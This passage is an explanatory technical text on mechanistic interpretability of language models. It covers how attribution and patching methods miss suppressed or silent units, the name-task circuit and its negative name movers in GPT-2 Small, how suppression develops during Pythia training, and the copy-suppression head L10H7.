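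Shrikumar and colleagues argue that a neuron can carry meaningful information even where its gradient is zero. Their first example is close to the three-unit network. A hidden unit has value 1 when both inputs are 0 and falls to 0 as their sum reaches 1, and the output rises as the hidden unit falls. When both inputs are 1, the gradient is zero, and setting either input to 0 changes nothing because the other input alone keeps the hidden unit off.

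Ablating one unit at a time can also miss suppression when two units are redundant. If k₁ and k₂ both suppress r, with r = ReLU(1 − 2k₁ − 2k₂), and both are at 1, then setting either to zero leaves a at 1. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both give each unit a credit of 1/2 when the reference has both units at 0. Nanda notes that the direction of patching makes the same difference. If a circuit needs only one of two units, removing either doesn't change the answer, but adding either to the contrasting run restores it.

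Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT must agree on k, because k is the only input and both methods require credits to add up to the change in output. With several inputs they can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different credits for two networks that compute the same function, because ratios of differences do not obey the chain rule in general. In their example, both networks subtract the second input from the first, but one applies a threshold of 1 after the subtraction and the other applies it before. For inputs of 3 and 1, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives credits of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network and 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 for both.

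Whether saturation matters depends on the task. Shrikumar and colleagues found that integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input on a handwritten-digit classifier, and they took this as a sign that saturation was uncommon there.

### A unit that is silent in both runs

All the methods that found r relied on r being active in the second run. Another network from Shrikumar and colleagues shows what happens without this. It computes the smaller of two non-negative inputs:

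h = ReLU(i₁ − i₂),  o = i₁ − h

For i₁ = 1 and i₂ = 3, h = ReLU(−2) = 0 and o = 1. The second input is suppressing h, because if i₂ were 0, h would be 1 and o would be 0. But h is also 0 in the reference run, where both inputs are 0. Patching h from that run therefore changes nothing, and the Rescale rule and integrated gradients both attribute the whole output to i₁. All three methods miss the suppression because the reference removes i₁, which would have turned h on, along with i₂, which kept it off.

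Shrikumar and colleagues address this with the RevealCancel rule, which treats the positive and negative inputs to a unit separately. The positive input raises h from 0 to 1 when the negative input is absent and leaves h unchanged when it is present, so the rule assigns it the average, +0.5. The negative input likewise gets −0.5. Because h is subtracted in computing o, i₁ gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and i₂ also gets 0.5. The rule comes close to the definition of a suppressed unit because it tests whether the unit would fire without its suppressor.

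Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function with the same inputs and call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one division of credit over the other. That seems fair if the question is which input limited the output. But giving all the credit to i₁ is misleading about which inputs the output depended on, because setting either input to 0 brings o to 0.

RevealCancel can also assign relevance to noise. When a unit is silent because its inputs are mostly noise, some positive inputs may still be cancelled by negative ones, and the rule assigns relevance to them. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network on simulated DNA to recognise, among other things, sequences that contain two particular motifs together. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes missed the relevance of one of the motifs. RevealCancel corrected this, but the results were less noisy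 when they applied it only to the fully connected layer and kept Rescale for the earlier layers, which detect motifs.

### Second-order corrections

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, try to repair attribution patching by measuring how fast the slope itself changes. If δ = u′ − u and H is the curvature of the output at the starting point, the corrected estimate for a single unit is

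estimate(u) + ½ H δ²

They also divide the size of the second term by the size of the first to get a reliability score. A large score means the original estimate needs correcting. They treat the score as infinite when the first term is 0.

In the three-unit network, this fails for both units. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so H is 0 everywhere except at the corners. The reliability score for r is therefore 0, which marks the estimate of −2 as trustworthy although it is twice the true effect. The rule for zeros flags k, but the correction adds 0. Zhang and Wang's multi-step version does better because it splits the change into smaller steps and measures the slope at the start of each, much as integrated gradients does. With five steps, one starts at k = 0.4, where the slope is not zero, and the estimate for k becomes −0.8.

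This test is not quite fair, because Zhang and Wang assume a smooth function. That assumption fits the activation functions in most current language models, but they don't establish how much error the ReLU in a sparse autoencoder adds. On real models, they measured the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of all true effects. In GPT-2 Small, on the name task, five steps reduced this error from 18.07% to 2.97%, compared with 3.30% for integrated gradients with 10 points. On factual recall in Pythia-410M, the error fell only from 68.65% to 64.41%, and integrated gradients gave a similar 63.91%.

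The correction can repair misses like the one for an attention head in GPT-2 Small. The head ranked 7th by its true effect, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The reliability score flagged it, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

Flagging every estimate of zero would be impractical for a sparse dictionary, because most features are at 0 in both runs and so have a difference of 0. It would make sense to flag only the features whose activation differs between the runs but whose estimate is still zero.

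### Scoring features against a second prompt

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, apply these ideas to the features of sparse autoencoders. For a pair of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", they take a metric m, for instance the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". They score each feature by its indirect effect:

IE(u) = m(first prompt, with u set to its value on the second prompt) − m(first prompt)

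They estimate this with attribution patching or with integrated gradients at 10 points, average it over many pairs, and keep the features whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value. Attribution patching was accurate for most features, but its estimates were too low in the earliest layers, so they used integrated gradients for their results.

A feature whose value is 0 on the first prompt can get a high score under this rule. If a plural-noun feature has the value 3 on "The teachers" and the slope of m is 0.5, its estimated effect is (3 − 0) · 0.5 = 1.5. The same formula gives r a score of −1 in the three-unit network if the integral is exact.

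Averaging effects before taking their absolute value can hide a unit whose effects differ in sign across pairs. In a data set where half the pairs start from a known name and half from an unknown one, patching r lowers a by 1 in the first half and raises it by 1 in the second. The signed effects average to 0, so the average does not detect r. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value on each pair before averaging, which gives 1. In their paired experiments, Marks and colleagues avoid the cancellation by defining the metric relative to each pair, so that it always compares the second prompt's correct verb with the first prompt's.

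For some applications, Marks and colleagues have single inputs rather than pairs, so they set each feature to 0 and estimate the change. If a feature is already at 0 on an input, its score there is 0 by definition, whatever would have happened if it had fired. They used this version to produce circuits for thousands of behaviours automatically, so those circuits contain only features that were active on at least some of the examples.

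Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use the same two settings to compare integrated gradients with a newer method, RelP. RelP freezes part of each nonlinear operation at its current value, so that the rest of the computation is linear, and then needs a single backward pass:

RelP(u) = (u − u′) · ∂m/∂u, with the slope taken in the linearised model

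On subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, RelP did better than integrated gradients in almost all settings, and about 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost completely. RelP's advantage on this task does not extend to saturated units. If we freeze a ReLU in the same way, an inactive unit has a factor of 0, so RelP detects r when the second prompt is an unknown name but still gives k a score of 0. Without a second prompt, Arora and colleagues set u′ to 0, which makes r's score 0 too. This matters less for the gated neurons they studied, which are rarely at exactly zero, than for sparse features.

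Both groups test a finished circuit by mean ablation, setting everything outside the circuit to its average and checking how much of the model's performance remains. In the three-unit network, a circuit that leaves out r would fail this test, because a would drop to 0 for a known name. With zero ablation, even a circuit with no units would pass on the same prompt, because r would be set to 0 and the biases alone would give a = 1.

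### The reference decides which silences count

Every measurement in this section compares a unit's value with a reference value, even when the formula omits it. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that gradient times input implicitly uses a reference of zero. A silent unit's value is also zero, so the difference is zero and this family of scores cannot detect the unit.

The table shows the effect on a of setting r to various reference values in the known-name run.

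| Reference for r | Value of r | Resulting a | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Another known name | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average over text in which r fires 1% of the time | 0.01 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| Average over equally many known and unknown names | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| An unknown name | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The third row is the most misleading, because an analyst may believe that mean ablation detects silent units. It does so only if the mean is taken over inputs on which the unit is often active. For a default-on feature, these are the kinds of prompts on which it is normally on.

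The usual advice on choosing a baseline does not help here. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal, such as a black image or, for text, an all-zero embedding. That works for a network's input, but for a unit inside the network, zero is neutral only if the unit is normally off. If the unit is normally on, a zero carries signal, and a zero baseline misses it.

Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For DNA, they used either the average frequencies of the four letters or several shuffled copies of each sequence. In a language model, the equivalent is a second prompt that differs from the first in one respect, and each such prompt reveals a different set of silent units. A question about an unknown person reveals r, whereas the original question in French would leave r at 0 and reveal features that depend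 on the language.

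## Attention heads that raise and lower names in GPT-2 Small and Pythia

The "Mary" and "John" in the earlier examples come from a task that interpretability researchers have studied in unusual detail. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the sensible next word is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of the second clause, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. They score it by the logit difference, the "Mary" logit minus the "John" logit, which is positive when the model gives the correct name the higher probability.

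The suppressors in this task are attention heads active in the trained model, so an analyst can find them without examining zero activations. Automated searches still miss one group of these heads because of the sign of its effect.

### How GPT-2 Small picks the name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the task through GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. L9H6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero. The model preferred the right name on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts built from 15 sentence templates. Its average logit difference was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John" on a typical prompt.

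Wang and colleagues propose a circuit of 26 heads. It begins at the second "John", where duplicate-token heads attend mostly to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Another pair of heads, the induction heads, gets the same information through the token after the first "John".

Four S-inhibition heads (L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10) then act at the last token, "to". The S stands for the subject, which is the repeated name. On average, these heads put 51% of their attention on the second "John", and they move what the earlier heads wrote there to the last token.

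The name movers, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, also act at the last token. On average, they put 59% of their attention on "Mary", and they raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors at name positions through each head's fixed matrix and converted the result to logits. For each name mover, the original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

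The S-inhibition heads mainly affect where the name movers attend, rather than the logit of "John" directly. Suppose a name mover's match scores for "Mary" and "John" are both 2, so that each name gets half of its attention. If the inhibition signal lowers the score for "John" to −1, the softmax gives "Mary" 95% of the attention, although her score has not changed, and the name mover copies mostly "Mary". When Wang and colleagues replaced this signal with one from prompts containing three unrelated names, the name movers shifted attention from "Mary" back to the first "John".

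The signal has two parts. One identifies the repeated name and the other identifies the position where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated them by taking the S-inhibition heads' outputs from prompts with different names, swapped positions, or both. The results roughly fit the formula

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · p + 0.99 · t

where p is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it is inverted, and t is 1 for the correct name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the wrong one of the two. Position therefore matters more than identity. With both parts inverted, the measured logit difference was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

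If repetition triggers the inhibition, repeating "Mary" should make the model err more often. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part in which John gives something away. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time. An extra mention of "John" instead left the error rate at 0.4%, so the longer prompt did not cause the errors.

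### Two heads that lower the right name

Wang and colleagues found the name movers by working backwards from the logits with *path patching*, a version of activation patching that changes a head's output only along chosen routes. To measure a head's direct effect on the logits, they replaced its output with its value from a prompt with three unrelated names and held all other heads at their original values. Otherwise, the change would also alter the outputs of later heads, and the measurement would include their effects.

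Patching a name mover this way substantially lowered the logit difference. Patching L10H7 or L11H10 raised it, so in the normal run these two heads push the model away from the right answer. Wang and colleagues call them *negative name movers*. They attend to names as the name movers do, but write in the opposite direction, so attending to "Mary" lowers the logit of "Mary". In the copying test with the sign of the head's matrix reversed, they scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

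Keeping the sign of each direct effect was essential here. Ranking heads by absolute effect would have marked these heads as important without showing that they oppose the rest, and listing only heads whose removal hurts the score would have left them out. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model hedge, since a confident wrong prediction incurs a high loss in training. On ordinary text, L10H7 mostly lowers the logits of tokens that earlier layers predict and that have already appeared.

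### Testing the circuit

A circuit should perform the task about as well as the whole model. To test this *faithfulness*, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, using averages over prompts with three unrelated names. The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the performance.

They also tested a smaller circuit without the negative name movers or the backup heads, which take over when the name movers are removed. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's. By this measure, the smaller circuit is more faithful than the larger one, even though it lacks two of the heads with the largest direct effects. This is probably because its errors cancel. Leaving out helpful heads lowers the score while leaving out negative ones raises it, and the score measures only the net effect.

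Removing the negative heads can also raise a circuit's score above that of the whole model. The larger circuit's logit difference was 4.07 with both heads removed, and 3.13 or 3.27 with only one removed, depending on which. The circuit that scores 4.07 does the task better than GPT-2 Small but describes the model less accurately, because it omits two heads that lower the score.

*Completeness* is a stricter test. It requires that the circuit and the model still match after the same heads have been removed from both:

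incompleteness = |score of circuit without K − score of model without K|

K is any set of heads from the circuit, and there are too many such sets to test them all. The 26-head circuit did well on random sets and on whole classes of heads, whereas the smaller circuit did not. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the worst sets by adding heads one at a time, they found mismatches of up to 3.09 for the 26-head circuit, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. The smaller circuit did about as badly on this search. Three of the four sets they list contain at least one negative name mover, but the sets mix heads from several classes, and they could not say what the circuit lacks.

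### Why automated searches drop negative heads

Wang and colleagues found this circuit largely by hand. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search. ACDC starts with the whole network and works from the output back to the input. At each connection between components, it replaces the value passed along with the value from a contrasting prompt. If this worsens the chosen score by less than a threshold τ, ACDC permanently deletes the connection.

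Whether ACDC keeps negative heads depends on the score it uses. Suppose the score is the logit difference and the threshold τ is 0.1, so ACDC deletes any connection whose removal lowers the score by less than 0.1. Removing a connection that contributes +0.5 lowers the score by 0.5, so ACDC keeps it. Removing one that contributes −0.5 raises the score by 0.5, so ACDC deletes it. It would do the same at any positive threshold, however large the negative effect.

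This matches what Conmy and colleagues observed when they maximised the logit difference, where ACDC did not find the negative name movers at any threshold. Some of the smaller circuits found by searches of this kind reached logit differences above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model on the same prompts. Dropping the negative heads probably explains only part of that excess, since the search can discard anything that lowers the score.

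Conmy and colleagues mostly used a different score, the KL divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the model's. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same, and it increases whether "Mary" gets too little probability or too much. In principle, this protects negative heads. Their results depended heavily on the threshold:

| Score and threshold | What ACDC recovered |
|---|---|
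| Logit difference, any threshold | No negative name movers |
| KL divergence, τ = 0.0575 | Nine heads, all from Wang and colleagues' circuit, but no negative name movers |
| KL divergence, τ = 0.00398 | 443 of 32,923 connections, including some to both negative name movers, and several heads outside the known circuit |

A rough calculation shows why the threshold has to be so low. Suppose that deleting a connection raises the probability of "Mary" from 49% to 60% and shrinks all other probabilities in proportion. The KL divergence from the original model is then about 0.025, so a search with τ = 0.0575 would delete the connection, while one with τ = 0.00398 would keep it.

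The nine heads at the higher threshold included name movers and S-inhibition heads and were enough to do the task. Conmy and colleagues contradict themselves on whether the nine also included previous-token heads, which mark each token with the one before it for the induction heads to use. The extra heads at the lower threshold are also hard to judge, because Conmy and colleagues count them as extraneous but warn that human-made circuits may miss important connections. The completeness test had already shown that the human-made circuit for this task was incomplete.

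Conmy and colleagues tried to fix this by keeping any connection whose removal changed the logit difference in either direction, but this recovered the known circuit even less well than maximising the logit difference did. They also tried matching the model's logit difference instead of maximising it. This made the search unstable, because whether a connection looked useful depended on whether the current circuit's logit difference was above or below the model's, and therefore on the order of deletions.

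The same problem can arise in searches over learned features. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) score each active feature in GPT-2 Small by its activation times its gradient and stop following any feature whose score is below a threshold. As stated, the rule uses the signed score, so it also cuts every feature that lowers the output.

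When they analysed a smaller circuit by hand and kept the signs, they found suppression easily. One feature fires on tokens inside square brackets. At the "3" in the test string "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", an opening-bracket feature contributed 314.2% of that feature's activation. Contributions sum to 100%, so others must have subtracted more than twice the final activation. The main suppressor was a closing-bracket feature. Keeping only the positive contributors would show why the feature fires inside brackets but not what turns it off when they close.

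### A signal that selects which name to avoid

Path patching shows that the S-inhibition heads influence the name movers, but not what their signal looks like. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for it in the weights. The matrix that determines what a GPT-2 Small head writes has 768 rows and columns, but it is a sum of only 64 simple pieces:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + s₆₄u₆₄v₆₄ᵀ

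Each piece reads one direction of its input and writes along one direction of the residual stream, with a strength s.

Merullo and colleagues measured how strongly the output of one head feeds into the match scores of another by multiplying their matrices and comparing the size of the product with the sizes of the factors. For whole heads, pairs known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. When they tested the pieces of the heads separately, a single piece of L8H6 scored five standard deviations above the average for its connection to the name mover L9H9. The other S-inhibition heads showed the same pattern.

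They then deleted these pieces one at a time and measured L9H9's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Deleting a head's best-connected piece generally reduced this difference by 7 to 14%, although deleting L7H3's had little effect. When they kept only the best-connected piece in each of the four heads, the difference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3. When they instead kept only the piece with the greatest overall strength, it fell to 0.04. So a few directions carry a large part of the signal, and they are not the directions in which the heads write most strongly.

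Each piece writes along a single line, so its output on a prompt is one number. Merullo and colleagues replaced the whole output of L8H10 with chosen points on its line. Points on one side made L9H9 avoid the first name in the prompt, and points on the other side made it avoid the second, regardless of which name was the right answer. The sign of the number therefore determines which name to avoid, so a negative value doesn't mean less inhibition. A value of zero selects neither name.

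Interventions on such narrow subspaces can give misleading results, because a patch may activate a pathway that the model does not normally use. As a check, Merullo and colleagues swapped the signals between closely matched prompts. This removed 97.5% of the logit difference, compared with −8% for a published baseline, but it reversed the model's choice in only 35% of cases. On average, the swap left the model with almost no preference. This supports their view that these directions are a main route for the signal, though other routes may also carry it.

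The same heads also help the model avoid repeating items in lists. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small a shopping list of several objects, followed by a second list with one of them missing, and tested whether it would name the missing object. With three objects, setting three of the inhibition signals by hand according to the position of the right answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86%. This shows that the signals can direct attention to the right item. The experimenters had to know the answer's position, however, so it doesn't show that the model could set the signals that well itself. With nine or ten objects, the regions of signal space for different positions became small and started to fragment.

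### How suppression develops during training

Both studies of GPT-2 Small examined the model only after training. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied how Pythia models learn the same task, using checkpoints that the developers had released from many stages of training. Accuracy here means the share of prompts on which the correct name has a higher logit than the other name, so chance is 0.5.

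In the model with 160 million parameters, accuracy fell to 31.7% at training step 2,000 and later rose to almost 100%. The model's error on a sample of ordinary text fell steadily over the same period, so the model was not getting worse in general. The dip also appeared in all nine other 160M runs that Dahiya and Blondin checked, with an average low point of 27.7%. It concerns only the relative order of the two names, because at step 2,000 the model's top prediction was neither of them on 98.67% of prompts.

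One cause was a set of heads that copied the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin selected heads whose replacement improved the answer on one set of prompts and tested them on another. They replaced each head's output with its average over prompts without a repeated name, so that the replacement favoured no particular name. At the low point, this raised the logit difference by 0.804 in the 160M model, 0.285 in the 410M model and 0.381 in the 1B model. To check that the heads were copying, they substituted another name only in what the heads read at the first "John", and the heads' contribution moved towards that name.

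The finished models also contain a head that lowers the repeated name's logit. Dahiya and Blondin picked the head whose replacement did the most damage at the end of training and traced it back through earlier stages of training. The table gives the head's attention from the last token to the second mention of the repeated name, and its direct contribution to that name's logit.

| Model and head | Attention at the low point | Contribution at the low point | Attention when mature | Contribution when mature |
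|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M, L8H9 | 0.0088 | −0.034 | 0.934 | −6.22 |
| 410M, L12H12 | 0.062 | −0.005 | 0.336 | −2.10 |
| 1B, L11H0 | 0.014 | −0.025 | 0.527 | −7.27 |

In the 160M model, the head's attention had already reached 0.849 a thousand steps after the low point, as accuracy began to recover.

These heads lower the wrong name, whereas the negative name movers in GPT-2 Small lower the right one, so the two have opposite effects on the logit difference. A search that maximises the logit difference would tend to keep L8H9 and discard L10H7. It would tend to miss suppression only when the suppressed name is the answer that the analyst has marked as correct. L8H9 lowers the logit of "John" directly, whereas the S-inhibition heads steer the attention of name movers. Merullo and colleagues found a separate head in Pythia 160M, L6H6, that steers a name mover's attention in the same way.

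The contrast in the table partly results from how Dahiya and Blondin chose the heads, since a head picked for its large effect at the end of training will usually look weaker earlier on. To better test whether the missing suppression accounts for the wrong answers, they copied the mature head's parameters into the same head of the early model, left everything else unchanged and ran the model normally. In the 160M model, the logit difference rose from −0.753 to +0.849, which is 35% of the total improvement by the end of training. The share was 68% for the 410M model and 41% for the 1B model, and accuracy rose to between 0.687 and 0.893.

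The transplant also suggests that the early model already carried the information the head needed, since the mature head worked from the early model's activations. Ablating L8H9 at the low point could hardly have revealed its importance, because the head had almost no effect to remove. It was more useful to compare it with the same head later in training.

The head is only part of the explanation, however. Replacing it in the mature 160M model lowered the logit difference by 2.66, but accuracy was still 0.78. In the 1B model, accuracy stayed at 0.99 without it.

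The effect of the second "John" also reversed during training. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the 160M model's activations at that position, the logit difference rose by 0.953 at the low point and fell by 4.123 at maturity. Random vectors of the same size had almost the same effects, so the changes came from losing the original information rather than from what replaced it. This information may mainly help the model copy "John" early in training and later indicate which name to suppress. The experiment cannot confirm this, because it replaces everything stored at that position.

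Copying also developed before suppression in two GPT-2 models trained separately at Stanford. At step 1,500, replacing the head that would later become the main suppressor had almost no effect, while removing early information about the repetition improved the answer. Dahiya and Blondin do not claim that these models use the same circuit as Pythia, and they do not know why copying develops first. They suggest that suppression may become useful only after a model has learned to raise the repeated name as a candidate.

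## Copy suppression: head L10H7 of GPT-2 Small

L10H7, one of the two negative name movers in GPT-2 Small, a small model from 2019, lowers the model's score for the right answer on the name task. Training adjusts every head to reduce the model's average loss, its error in predicting text, so it would be unlikely to leave a head that only made predictions worse. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, therefore studied what the head does on ordinary text. They believed theirs was the most complete account so far of any component in a language model.

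Their main example is the saying "All's fair in love and war". After "All's fair in love and", the model goes through three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict "love", a word that is already in the text.
2. At "and", L10H7 attends back to "love".
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", so that "war" can win.

In a post about the work, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report that without L10H7 the model predicts "love and love". They call the head's behaviour copy suppression. It occurs only when earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the context.

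To see what the earlier layers predict, McDougall and colleagues used the *logit lens*, which multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix, as if the model ended there. They ran the model on OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training text, and mean-ablated the head. Half of the head's benefit came from 5% of the tokens. In a sample of these, 80% met three conditions that correspond to the three steps. One of the ten strongest predictions before the head was a token already in the context, that token was one of the two the head attended to most, and its logit was one of the ten the head lowered most. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", for example, the head lowers the logit of "Adobe", and the correct next word is "passwords".

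### Why the head hurts the name task but helps on ordinary text

In every prompt in the name task, the correct answer already appears in the context. The name movers predict "Mary", which appears earlier in the prompt, and L10H7 lowers that name's logit just as it would lower the logit for "love". On ordinary text, though, a word that the model is about to repeat is often wrong.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows when suppression is worthwhile. Suppose the model gives "love" a probability of 60% and "war" 20% before the head acts, and the head then lowers the logit of "love" by 1.5.

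| | Before | After | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "love" is correct | 60% | 25% | 0.51 | 1.38 |
| "war" is correct | 20% | 37% | 1.61 | 0.98 |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. It rises by 0.87 if "love" is correct and falls by 0.63 if any other token is. The head helps on average if the copied token is correct in fewer than about 42% of such cases. In the name task, the copied token is always correct.

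A model is calibrated if the tokens to which it gives a probability of 60% are correct 60% of the time. If they are correct only 30% of the time, the model is overconfident, and lowering their logits reduces the loss. McDougall and colleagues found that most heads make GPT-2 Small's predictions more concentrated and more overconfident, while L10H7 spreads them out and reduces overconfidence. They also write that removing L10H7's direct effect turns the model from overconfident to underconfident. Removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more overconfident, so one of the two statements is probably a mistake.

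L10H7 lowers the average loss, but it raises the loss on almost as many tokens as it helps. Most heads in the last three layers are also harmful on more than a quarter of tokens.

Copy suppression also explains *anti-induction heads*, which Anthropic researchers had described earlier. If a text contains "Barack Obama" and later "Barack" again, an induction head attends to "Obama" and raises its logit, while an anti-induction head attends to "Obama" and lowers it. McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several models for anti-induction on repeated sequences of random tokens and for copy suppression on the name task. Among heads with positive scores on both, the two scores were strongly correlated, and L10H7 had the highest score on each test. Random tokens contain no names or grammar, so the head is unlikely to have a rule specific to indirect objects.

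### Reading the head's behaviour from its weights

A head's weights apply to every text, not only to the examples studied. McDougall and colleagues built two square matrices from L10H7's weights, each with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary of roughly 50,000.

Both matrices need a vector that stands for "this token is at this position". The obvious choice is the token's embedding, but GPT-2 Small mostly relies on the output of its first MLP instead. Deleting the original embedding from the residual stream after that MLP even lowered the loss slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. McDougall and colleagues therefore used the first MLP's output, computed without attention to other tokens, and called it the *effective embedding*. If E contains one such vector per token and W_U is the unembedding matrix, the two matrices are

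output matrix = W_U · W_OV · E

attention matrix = W_U · W_QK · E

where W_OV is the fixed matrix that determines what the head writes, and W_QK is the one that determines its match scores. Transposes are left out here.

Each column of the output matrix shows how all the logits change if the head attends only to one token. In the column for "love", the diagonal entry is the effect on "love" itself. For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry is among the ten most negative in its column, and for 98.86% it is in the most negative 5%. On real text, when the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time.

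Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "the" and "that". The head often suppresses a token related to the one it attends to more than the attended token itself. In a passage about "private prisons", it attends to "prisons" and mainly suppresses "prison", which the model was about to predict. In 42% of the cases on real text, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but not first, and in 90% of those the first was a related form, such as a plural or another form of the same verb. Related tokens have similar vectors, but McDougall and colleagues think the similarity is too weak to explain this fully.

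Each row of the attention matrix corresponds to one token the model might be about to predict, and its entries are the head's match scores with every token that might appear earlier. If the head attends most to earlier copies of the predicted token, the diagonal entry should be the highest in its row. This holds for 95.72% of rows.

A head that merely matched similar vectors would also have a strong diagonal, because GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, which makes the vector for "the next token will be love" resemble the vector for "the current token is love". As a baseline, McDougall and colleagues replaced W_U in the attention matrix with the effective embedding, so that each row stands for a current token instead of a predicted one. The diagonal entries then ranked much lower. For a duplicate-token head, which attends to earlier copies of the current token, the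 match was better with the effective embedding. L10H7 is therefore not just matching similar vectors.

### An ablation that keeps only copy suppression

Neither matrix shows how much of the head's total effect is copy suppression, so McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else the head does and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They considered only the head's direct effect on the logits, which accounts for most of its effect on the loss.

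A head's output is a sum of vectors, one from each position to which it attends. The ablation restricts this sum in two ways:

- *Attention restriction.* It keeps the vectors from the 5% of context tokens that the logit lens shows as the most strongly predicted, and replaces the others with averages.
- *Output restriction.* It keeps only the part of each vector that lies along the attended token's own unembedding direction, and only if that part is negative.

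In "All's fair in love and", the model is predicting "love" at "and", so the ablation keeps the vector from "love", but only the part that lowers the logit of "love". If the head also directly raised the logit of "war" or lowered that of "hate", the ablation would remove those effects.

McDougall and colleagues compared the predictions before and after with the KL divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p · log(p/q)

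The sum runs over all possible next tokens, p is a token's probability in the intact model, and q is its probability after the ablation. They averaged this over OpenWebText for the restricted head and for a full mean ablation of its direct effect:

effect explained = 1 − D_restricted / D_mean-ablated

If removing the head entirely gave an average divergence of 0.100 and the restricted head gave 0.023, copy suppression would explain 77% of the effect.

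| Restriction applied | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Attention only | 95.2% |
| Output only | 81.1% |
| Both | 76.9% |

Most of the unexplained effect comes from the ablation's output restriction. Suppression of related words probably contributes, since the restriction keeps only the attended token's own direction. The explanation works best where removing the head changed the predictions most, with copy suppression explaining 88.1% of the head's effect in the top 1% of cases.

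McDougall and colleagues applied these ablations to every head in layers 9 to 11. L10H7's 76.9% was the highest score, but many heads that are not known for suppression also scored above 50%. The score also depends on the measure. The 76.9% is based on KL divergence, which gives little weight to tokens with low probabilities, even when one of them is the correct answer. The ablation preserved 82% of the head's average effect on the loss, but only 45% when every change in the loss, up or down, counted as an error. The ablation therefore reproduces the head's average benefit much better than its effect on individual tokens.

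### What determines when the head acts

The ablation uses the attention weights that L10H7 computed in the normal run, so it doesn't test what determines when the head acts or how strongly. It tests which tokens the head attends to and what it writes, but not why "love" received, say, 40% of the attention rather than 4%.

The attention matrix suggests that the more strongly earlier layers predict a token, the more the head attends to it. McDougall and colleagues tested this by recomputing the attention to each token from only the part of the residual stream along that token's unembedding direction. This version explained just 25% of the head's effect, even without any restriction on the output. Allowing related words to count, and fitting a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary, raised this to 61%. In 39 of the 57 worst remaining failures, the intact head had attended most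 to a capitalised word. McDougall and colleagues suspect that the head was still doing copy suppression in these cases and that their formula missed it.

In their post, McDougall and colleagues say they were long convinced that the unembedding direction was the head's main input, because they had only run experiments that made it look that way. The 95.72% figure comes from idealised inputs that contain only a predicted token. It shows that this signal is enough to direct the head's attention, but not that it usually does so in real text. The rest of the input comes largely from the same components that make the prediction, and McDougall and colleagues do not know what it represents.

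Having the answer in the context is not enough to activate a negative head. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compares the name task with a task about coloured objects, in which the model also has to copy a word from the prompt. The two circuits share most of their parts, but one of the few major differences is that a negative head activates on the name task.

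### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues had noticed that removing the name movers hurt performance on the name task less than expected. Copy suppression explains part of this. If an analyst ablates the heads that predict "Mary", L10H7 has less to suppress, so it lowers the "Mary" logit by less. This offsets some of the drop in the logit caused by the ablation.

McDougall and colleagues measured this by ablating the three name movers and recording how much each later head contributed to the logit difference before (x) and after (y). A head's share of the self-repair is

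(y − x) / (sum of y − x over all later heads)

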